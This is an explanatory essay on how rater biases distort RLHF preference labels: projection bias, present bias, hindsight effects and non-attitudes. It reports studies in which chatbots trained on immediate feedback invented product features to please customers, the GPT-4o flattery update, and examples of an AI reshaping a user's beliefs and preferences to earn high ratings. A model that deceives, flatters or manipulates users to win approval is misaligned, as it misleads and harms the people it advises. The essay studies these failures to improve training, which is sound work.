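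Three hours is the right amount, so her bad forecast does no harm as long as she is free to stop. But if she had to commit to six hours in advance, as Kaufmann suggests might happen to someone who agrees to grade exams, 18 in unpleasantness would cancel out 18 in benefits, leaving her 4.5 worse off than if she had stopped after three.

Payment by the batch can also mislead people. Suppose a rater with the same tastes and the same α gets 12 for finishing a six-hour batch and nothing for part of one. The batch really costs the rater 18, so they should turn it down, but at the start it seems to cost 9. By the same formula, the remaining work never seems to cost more than 12, so the rater finishes the batch and ends up 6 worse off. If the batch paid 11, the rater would give up after about 50 minutes and earn nothing.

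Kaufmann's model of how long people work suggests that raters who accept fixed batches will label many items while more tired than they expected. In the model, people with two tasks also spend too long on the first, because they overestimate how much energy they will have for the second. The model doesn't cover how well people work, and fatigue matters for the data only if tired raters give different labels, as they may have done on the second pass in the hate-speech experiment by Kern and colleagues.

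### Present bias and exaggerated feelings

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. It doesn't require a mistaken forecast. Augenblick and Rabin found that people chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the same day than for any later date, and estimated that they counted later costs and benefits at 0.83 of their full value. (Economists call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

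If both answers will be useful only later, present bias reduces the value of each by the same proportion. In the example of the hurried rater, the values of 8 and 6 would fall to about 6.6 and 5.0, and the detailed answer would still have the higher value. Present bias can't explain the snack choices either, because every snack was a week away. However, it could affect a real comparison, because the rater has to read the detailed answer now and may mark it down to avoid the effort. A developer could separate present bias from projection bias by changing the rater's state while keeping the timing of the consequences the same, or by changing the timing while keeping the state the same.

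In theory, people can be fully aware of their present bias. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that such awareness makes little sense for projection bias, because anyone who knew their current forecast was wrong would presumably correct it. They allow that people may know about the general tendency, like a shopper who avoids the supermarket before lunch. In practice, people seem to have little insight into present bias either. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that their participants were aware of at most 24% of their present bias.

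Projection bias often occurs alongside overestimating how strongly an event will affect one's feelings, even though overestimating the effect means expecting too much change. In one comparison that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people who were not on dialysis predicted that life on it would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Healthy people may exaggerate the misery if they underestimate how much they would get used to the treatment. With α = 0.5, the formula would produce their forecast if dialysis rated 0.22 for someone who had not adapted to it at all (0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.39).

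Other possible causes are that people exaggerate the importance of whatever a question makes them think about, or that patients and healthy people use the scale differently. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research that counts against both explanations. Prompts to think about the rest of a patient's life lowered healthy people's estimates instead of raising them, and more precise scales widened the gap. Loewenstein and colleagues also note that people expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it. Their formula doesn't allow for this kind of mistake, where people get the direction of change wrong.

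Both errors could affect harm ratings. A rater might predict that a chatbot's blunt refusal would upset a user for days, when most users would have forgotten it by the afternoon. Projection bias would be a good explanation if the forecast depended on the rater's own mood. If calm and irritable raters overestimated the upset equally, another cause would be more likely.

### Guessing what other people want

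Developers sometimes ask raters to predict what users would want. People tend to assume that others share their tastes, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. This can happen even when the rater is calm and their own tastes don't change over time. For example, a programmer who has always liked terse answers may assume that beginners like them too.

This assumption can be reasonable. If the only person whose opinion you know is yourself, your own taste is some evidence about other people's. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch therefore designed their main experiment so that people had better information than their current feelings. One group of workers said how many extra grids they would do for $2 after completing five, and another how many they would do for $3 after completing twenty. Separate groups of people, who also had to count symbols in twenty grids, then guessed the workers'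 average answers:

| Who was guessing | About whom | Average guess, grids per dollar | Workers' average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh workers | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Tired | Tired workers | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Fresh | Tired workers | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Tired | Fresh workers | 8.4 | 10.6 |

People accurately guessed the willingness of workers in their own state but misjudged workers in the other state. Fresh guessers overestimated tired workers' willingness by 50%, though some of that error probably came from not having done twenty grids yet. Tired guessers underestimated fresh workers' willingness by about 21%, even though they had been fresh themselves less than half an hour earlier.

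One group guessed about fresh workers twice, first while fresh and again when tired. The first guesses were accurate on average. The second were 19% lower, even though the guessers had learned nothing new about fresh workers, and the number of guesses close enough to earn a bonus fell by about a quarter. This is the experiment's strongest evidence because the same people's guesses became less accurate. Guessers who had called themselves extremely confident at least once revised their guesses more than the rest, so asking raters how sure they are may not help identify unreliable labels.

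The order of the questions mattered too. People who first made a high guess about tired workers then guessed 11.2 for fresh workers, with no sign of the underestimate. They may have stayed close to their earlier number. Projection bias could therefore show up in some raters' labels and be masked in others', depending on what they judged first.

An older study that Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch describe looks even more like text labelling. People all read the same short story about hikers lost in the woods and said whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers. Those who had just done at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise were more likely to say thirst.

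None of these studies asked people to compare chatbot answers. The error in a label from such a comparison depends on α multiplied by how much the rater's preferences change between states. Willingness to do tedious work changes a lot with tiredness, but preferences between two explanations of photosynthesis may hardly change, in which case even an α of 0.5 would cause little error.

### Could stress among raters affect a chatbot's manner?

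In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, an article dated 30 September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk define a rater state shift as a systematic, sustained change in a rater's state that working conditions help to cause. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. The strain could come from comparing answers to prompts that describe abuse or self-harm, or carry over from safety labelling that the same people do.

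The idea that strain makes raters favour validating answers is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown the effect. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence about preference comparisons is limited. In their illustrative example, if 20% of labels came from strained raters, and strain made those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, that answer's overall share would rise by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03). If the two answers were equally good, its share would rise from 50% to 53%, and a reward model would score it about 0.12 higher than the other.

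Fine-tuning could magnify this small difference. In an idealised version of RLHF, the odds that the chatbot gives the validating answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With λ = 1 the odds rise by 13%, but with λ = 0.1 they more than triple.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires companies' private data. The others concern chatbots. For instance, affected models should be especially validating when prompts are about grief or loneliness, but no different from other models on factual questions. They should also spend more of each answer validating before suggesting what to do, and refuse less often when a message hints at suicide.

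A company might, however, deliberately train a chatbot to behave this way, so finding the behaviour would be weak evidence about the raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recognise. Their planned pilot would put 200 prompts to three versions of one openly available model to check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. It can't test the effect of strain on people, partly because another language model, GPT-4o, rated the new comparisons used to train the model being tested.

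The article doesn't discuss projection bias, but the two ideas fit together. Strained raters who say which answer they like at that moment may be reporting a real preference accurately. If they have to say what an ordinary user would like, they could in principle correct for their own state, but the counting experiment suggests that they would correct too little. A developer could test this without distressing anyone by randomly assigning raters to compare the same pairs of answers for an imagined user after either five or twenty dull items.

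### Estimating one person's bias

It is difficult to measure α from choices alone. The hurried rater's forecasts of 5 and 6.5 could come from an α of 0.5 and later values of 8 and 6, or from no bias and later values of 5 and 6.5. To tell these apart, a developer would need to know how the rater values the answers in both states. In the example, the rater values the detailed answer 5 points less than the short one now and 2 points more later, but forecasts that it will be worth 1.5 points less. The forecast includes only 3.5 points of the 7-point change, which gives an α of 0.5.

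Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, try to estimate individual bias from shopping records instead. In their model, a buyer wants one item, such as a video game, and can buy it alone at full price or in a discounted bundle with another item they don't currently need. The buyer has to guess how likely they are to want the second item later. A buyer with projection bias will underestimate that probability if their interest is going to grow and overestimate it if their interest is going to fade.

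Probe gives each person a parameter that distorts this probability upward or downward. It also accounts for the price they expected to pay, because a bundle that costs less than expected feels like a gain. It learns each person's parameters from past purchases. Li and Zhao report that it predicts purchases with a better balance of precision and recall than earlier methods, meaning it is better at finding the people who buy without wrongly including too many who don't.

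Better predictions don't prove that the parameter measures projection bias. Someone may buy a bundle because they overestimate their future interest, because they enjoy a bargain, or because they rightly expect to play the second game. A parameter that raises the apparent probability could partly reflect each of these reasons.

Applying the method to labels would be even harder. A preference comparison usually lacks the price and the clear question about future use that come with choosing between a game and a bundle. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that RLHF datasets often include timestamps but rarely any direct measure of the rater's state, and don't always identify the rater. A developer who doesn't know which labels came from the same person can't estimate that person's bias.

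## What do ratings given before the outcome is known get wrong?

When people rate advice straight after reading it, they have to guess how it will turn out. Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel and the user rates the answer 9 out of 10, but the stay turns out to be worth a 4. The user was in a lively mood while booking and overestimated how much they would want a bar downstairs after a long flight, which might account for 2 points of the 5-point gap. Building work next door, which neither the user nor the chatbot knew about, might account for 1. The chatbot's invented claim that the room was quiet might account for the other 2.

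Only the effect of the user's mood is projection bias. The user also doesn't know about the building works, and that gap would mislead even someone who could predict their own wishes perfectly. The chatbot's made-up claim about a quiet room makes the user too optimistic. Showing the user the hotel's listing would correct that claim, but it wouldn't reveal the building works or make the user feel jet-lagged.

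Raters' optimism is probably the most serious problem for training when the answer itself produces it, because the chatbot controls what the answer says. If made-up reassurances raise ratings, training on those ratings will produce more of them.

### A chatbot that invents a feature

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem by defining two values for a conversation. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects from the conversation, given what they believe when it ends. The hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world that isn't given the chatbot's answer. Both definitions keep the user's preferences fixed, so they cover false beliefs and missing information but not projection bias.

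Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. If a listing doesn't mention the resolution and such sets have a 30% chance of being 8K, the hindsight value of buying one is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot convinces the user that the chance is 95%, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The chatbot has raised the value the user expects by 1.3, but the hindsight value is still −0.4.

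Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each shopping task went as follows:

1. The chatbot saw the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The customer had one absolute requirement and, in some tasks, also wanted the lowest price.
2. The customer talked to the chatbots of two stores and decided in each whether to buy something.
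3. With immediate feedback, the customer then said which store's service was better. With hindsight feedback, the customer first learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement.
4. The developers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

No people gave feedback during training. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and made the comparisons.

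In one example, the customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. Options A and C were both 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its description didn't give a resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback described B as 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C. In another example, none of the televisions was 8K. The first chatbot described two of them as 8K, while the second replied that none met the requirement.

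Liang and colleagues measured true utility by what the customer bought. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so C would score 1 and A would score 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or about 0.77. They also had the simulated customers rate their satisfaction, and rescaled the ratings from −1 to 1.

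The table shows the results for shopping with a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model, as in the three steps of RLHF. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
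| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, and none scores below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. Customers still rated the chatbot about 4.9 out of 5 on average. Results for restaurants and courses followed the same pattern.

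Hindsight feedback made the chatbot much more useful, but its score of 0.18 is still modest, since a perfect adviser would score 1 whenever a suitable product was available. The customers rated this chatbot lower than the other, at about 3.8 out of 5, so a company that chose between them by satisfaction would pick the one that invents features.

### Do real customers make the same mistake?

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, randomly assigning 10 people to each chatbot in each of 10 shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating afterwards. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

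| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before people knew the outcome hardly differed between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47), so they were a poor guide to whether it had helped.

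This is good evidence that people believe invented features and rate them highly until they find out the features are invented. The differences are large, although 10 scenarios are a narrow sample of shopping and nobody spent their own money. But the study can't show anything about projection bias, because participants received a fixed requirement. They learned a fact between the two ratings, but what they wanted didn't change.

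The study also doesn't show that a language model is a good substitute for people in training. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people in each of 10 other scenarios which of two stores they preferred. The majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B every time, and the model's decisions to buy or leave matched people's decisions 95% of the time. But agreement in all 10 scenarios would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate were only 74%. Taking the majority of 30 people also removes most of the variation between them, including any that comes from their moods.

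*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that language models can play people with mistaken beliefs. The models had to act as students with a particular misconception. Once they received feedback, they tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again, whether or not the feedback addressed the mistake. A simulated customer might similarly give up a false belief sooner than a real customer would.

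Models are getting better at imitating people. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a small model that averaged 64.6 across 23 tests of human simulation, about the same as GPT-5.5 and other leading models of the time. But the tests covered skills such as conversation and role-play, and a model could do well on them without being able to predict how a tired person will feel about a hotel.

### What if the simulated outcome is wrong?

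Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes are useful even if they're inaccurate, because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user. If the simulator gives an unlabelled television a 30% chance of being 8K when the real chance is 10%, praising the television won't change that estimate, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

The argument is right about exaggeration, but the chatbot also chooses what to recommend, and training can favour whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose a demanding exercise plan is worth 10 to someone who keeps to it and −5 to someone who gives up, while a moderate plan is always worth 3. If 80% of simulated users keep to the demanding plan, its average value in the simulation is 8 − 1 = 7. If only 30% of real users do, its actual average value is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. A chatbot trained on the simulated outcomes would learn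 to recommend the worse plan without making any false claims about it.

When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model in one test, true utility with PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging, but a simulated shop is an easy case because the simulator only has to compare a purchase with a list of features. Predicting whether someone will keep exercising is much harder, and errors in those predictions are likely to be larger and more systematic.

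Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater's choices get closer to ideal ones as the rater sees further ahead. If the rater sees N steps of the outcome, the steps they don't see can change the difference between two options by at most γ^(N+1) × (range of rewards) ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0 and about 0.05 for N = 50. The proof is only about how much of the outcome the rater sees, so it doesn't cover cases where what they see is wrong.

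AI agents' choices can depend heavily on whether the information they get about outcomes is accurate. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that chose between actions using notes about what each action would lead to. Notes with the true next observation raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled simulated notes so that they described the wrong actions, accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower than with no notes. Human raters might be more sceptical of such notes, or they might trust a vivid prediction even more.

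A simulation can occasionally be better than the real thing, though. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) reports that agents trained in a simulated office environment scored 64.7 on tasks involving two applications, compared with 60.8 for agents trained in the original environment. The original gave only short, fixed error messages, while the simulation explained what had gone wrong, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. A simulated outcome might similarly help raters by drawing attention to a consequence they would otherwise miss. However, a person's later wishes may be harder to simulate because they don't follow definite rules as office software does.

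Simulated outcomes are least promising for reducing projection bias. A rater can read that it is now week five of the exercise plan, it's raining and a run is scheduled, but they are still warm and rested as they read. The office workers in the snack experiment knew when their snack would arrive, and their present hunger still affected their choice. Describing the future helps raters who hadn't thought about it, but probably helps less if they can't imagine wanting something different.

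A chatbot can also learn bad behaviour because of what the simulation leaves out. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A cost $950 and option B cost $770, and both had adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The true utility of that purchase is 770 ÷ 950, or about 0.81, so the customer did fairly well but overpaid by $180. In training, customers learned only whether the product they had bought was suitable, so they had no reason to give a chatbot a lower rating for hiding a cheaper one.

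### What happened when ChatGPT learned from thumbs-up ratings

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the clearest case of immediate ratings causing trouble in a widely used product. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

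The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But we can't attribute the whole problem to the thumbs data, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects. The case still shows that ratings can look good during both training and testing while a model is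 getting worse, because the same kind of short-term approval influences both.

### Conversations that users like and may later regret

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for the same problem in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a conversation potentially disempowering if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user hands moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. For example, Claude might confirm that a stranger is following the user, call a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

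An automated classifier flagged a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks involving value judgements and actions were rarer. Milder risks were more common, especially in conversations about relationships.

To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the classifier on more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

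The ratings after an action are low partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. The signs they looked for often included expressions of regret, such as a user saying that a message "wasn't me", and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs up. Users who sent a message and were pleased with the result would be harder to find. The low ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that people change their minds once they see the consequences.

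The high ratings for potentially harmful conversations are more informative, though they don't prove that people prefer to be misled. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Anthropic also warns that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

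A reward model won't necessarily learn this preference. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more answers did little to change how often the pick was disempowering. So the reward model did not favour these answers as strongly as the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it hadn't learned to avoid them either.

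In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), users' mood was 2.5 percentage points better with an AI that tried to build a relationship with them than with one that avoided doing so. This benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and users' psychological and social health did not improve. A rating from the first session would therefore have overstated the friendlier AI's value.

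The harm from an answer may not appear in the conversation that users rate. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included an experiment in which 1,400 American adults were to have 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to use no AI. If flattery makes talking to friends less satisfying, a user could honestly rate every conversation with the chatbot highly and still be worse off.

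### Asking again after two days

One response is to ask people for a second rating after they have used the advice. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, that does this. When someone finishes a conversation with a chatbot about, say, travel or shopping, BITE prompts them to rate it. If an email then arrives that shares the conversation's topic and many of its words, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the user the original conversation and prompts them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

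Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 got a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Most of the changes were downward:

| | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | > 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | > 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |

A fifth rating, for harmfulness, rose 15 times and never fell. The p-values look high for such lopsided numbers, presumably because the test treated each participant, not each rating, as one observation. That is the right approach when eight people supply all the data, but it leaves little evidence. None of the results would remain significant after a strict correction for five tests.

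A second rating can reflect what people learn later. One interview participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then found out that the employer had repealed it. Another discussed a school project, then read several papers and raised their rating for accuracy.

It is less clear that consequences caused most of the changes. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, and an email that uses the same words doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. BITE's question also implies that a change might be appropriate, which could be a framing effect. Researchers could test this by asking some people for a second rating after the same delay but before they had used the advice. If their ratings fell just as much, the outcome wouldn't explain the drop.

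Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the study as a test of a way to collect data, and they did not train a model on the ratings. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether people's judgement had improved, their expectations had changed, or knowing the outcome had distorted their view of the original answer. (Waiting for ratings also has practical costs for developers.)

### Later judgements have their own errors

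People who know how something turned out tend to remember it as more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Suppose a chatbot correctly says there is a 5% chance of rain, and the user's picnic ends in a downpour. The user may feel the chatbot should have warned them more strongly and give its answer a low rating. A chatbot trained on many such ratings might learn to attach a warning to everything.

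Luck causes a different problem, because its effects don't necessarily cancel out over many ratings. A comparison records which outcome was better but loses most of the information about how much better it was. Suppose cautious financial advice always leaves the user 1 unit better off. Risky advice leaves them 2 units better off nine times out of ten and 20 units worse off otherwise, an average loss of 0.2. Under the standard choice model with β = 1, raters who compare the two after seeing one outcome of each will prefer the risky advice about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.73). The reward model will score the risky advice about 0.65 higher, although it is worse by 1.2 on average.

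In this case, a rater who understood the odds and hadn't seen the outcome would give a better label, preferring the cautious advice 77% of the time. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an average over possible outcomes, so it doesn't have this flaw, but showing raters a single simulated outcome doesn't give them that average. The problem didn't arise in the simulated shops, where a television either had 8K resolution or didn't, but it would affect advice about money, health or careers, where rare outcomes can matter most. Developers could reduce the problem by showing raters the range of likely outcomes and their probabilities.

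Waiting to collect a rating may replace the influence of one mood with that of another. For example, a traveller who rates a hotel during a delayed journey home may judge it more harshly than they would have at breakfast there.

Changed tastes are the hardest problem, especially if the AI changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that calming her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than encouraging her to keep to her diet, so it calms her worries, and she ends up contentedly eating junk food. Her final rating is high and sincere, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

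In another of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. By Bob's original standards, this is worth −100, but once he believes them, he values each further showing at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will turn him into a believer if it has at least three chances to show him the material, since −100 + 100 + 100 is above zero. In the Anthropic study, some users adopted false beliefs and still rated their conversations highly, which suggests that something like this could happen with real ratings. Asking Bob later would make the label worse, because by then he would no longer object to what the AI had shown him.

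Sticking to people's original preferences isn't reliable either. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count when a person changes, and find that all eight either allow influence the person wouldn't want or are so cautious that they would have the AI do nothing in many cases.

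This objection is much weaker when the rater learns a new fact before giving the later rating. A customer who discovers that their television isn't 8K knows more than they did in the shop and still wants the same thing, so the second rating is clearly the better label. Alice's ratings both accurately report what she wanted at the time, so a developer who prefers one of them is deciding whether the assistant should serve her earlier or later preferences.

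## Is there a settled preference for these effects to distort?

Calling a label distorted assumes that the rater already had an undistorted judgment. This assumption is harmless for factual labels, because the truth doesn't depend on what the rater thinks, but it is more doubtful for opinions, since people may have no view on a question until someone asks it.

The three biases depend to different degrees on the assumption that people have settled preferences. People can overestimate their control even if their preferences are vague. A forecast affected by projection bias can be compared with what the person later wants. Framing effects depend on the assumption most, because if each wording creates a preference where none existed, there was no preference for either wording to distort.

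### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many of them seemed to have no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and suggest that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. A rating slider without that option collects a number even from people who have no opinion.

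In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. If both answers came from one stable ranking, they would agree. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question makes prominent. Similarly, a rater might pick answer A in a comparison but give answer B the higher score out of 100.

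A constructed preference still contains some information. Suppose a rater can think of three reasons to like a cautious answer and one to dislike it, and one of the four comes to mind at random each time. The rater will favour the answer 75% of the time. The standard choice model represents this as a reward difference of about 1.1 with β = 1. The problem arises when the form's wording determines which reason comes to mind, because the label then depends on the form as well as the rater.

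### Four types of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether labels contain preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four types, and applied these to cases where a rater had given the same chatbot answer very different scores:

| Type of response | What the rater is doing | Cases | Example |
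|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without an opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view from whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a real attitude, in this case an unsettled one | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

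The 44 cases come from a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They had 1,500 people talk to chatbots and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same rater gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores at least 15 points apart. The gap averaged 35 points.

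The 57% figure is the share of non-attitudes among cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't apply to labels in general. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. They also give a broader figure of 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, but 70 of these pairs had identical prompts with different answers, which a rater can score differently without being inconsistent.

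The sorting is also partly circular. A case counted as a non-attitude largely because the researchers couldn't think of a reason to have a preference about its content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, ended up in that group. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence that the types are meaningful, but they had used the content to help assign the types.

These may not have been repeated judgments over time. According to Kirk and colleagues, after the first turn of a conversation each rater scored two answers from the same model side by side. Both answers to a prompt like "Hello" could easily be identical. Raters who saw the same answer twice might move the sliders apart because they thought they had to pick a winner. The scores would still be poor measures of the answer, but they wouldn't show that anyone's opinion had changed between occasions.

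### Are the reworded requests really equivalent?

To study framing, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, the dataset of chatbot requests scored for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Text-similarity software found seven pairs of similar requests. One researcher judged that three pairs were the same request in different words and the other four differed in harm.

The three equivalent pairs produced 281 comparisons between a rater's two scores. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to one request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The pairs produced quite different results:

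| Subject of the pair | Comparisons | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. In the app pair, many raters changed their scores a lot, but the changes almost cancelled out, so averaging over enough raters would remove most of the effect. Some of the variation is probably random error. Because raters saw each request only once, nobody knows how much their scores would have differed with the same wording, so the 16.7% isn't an estimate of how often wording changed a judgment.

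The requests in each pair may also differ in meaning. One reactor request asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could read the first as sabotage and the second as a reckless attempt to generate more electricity. In the app pair, one request says the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps.

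Some of the similar pairs in PluriHarms may be two versions of the same request that were meant to differ in harm, which adds to this worry. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two.

Raters can also pass this test without judging carefully. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 will give similar scores to any two requests, whether or not one is a rewording of the other. The Goldman Sachs pair looks stable partly because most people scored both requests near 0. In the four pairs meant to differ, raters scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes, but acknowledge that the raters may have had unusual values.

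Their small follow-up survey adds little. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded requests, among other items. The average shift was 17.7 points, and the effect was significant for one pair (p = 0.025). But only two people (about 13%) changed any score by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with that average. If the other 13 had all moved 10 points in the same direction, those two would have had to move about 68 points each to produce it.

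### Which raters count as inconsistent?

The most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. This filter doesn't use the reworded pairs. It groups the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates a ratio for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected in random groups of the same size from all their scores

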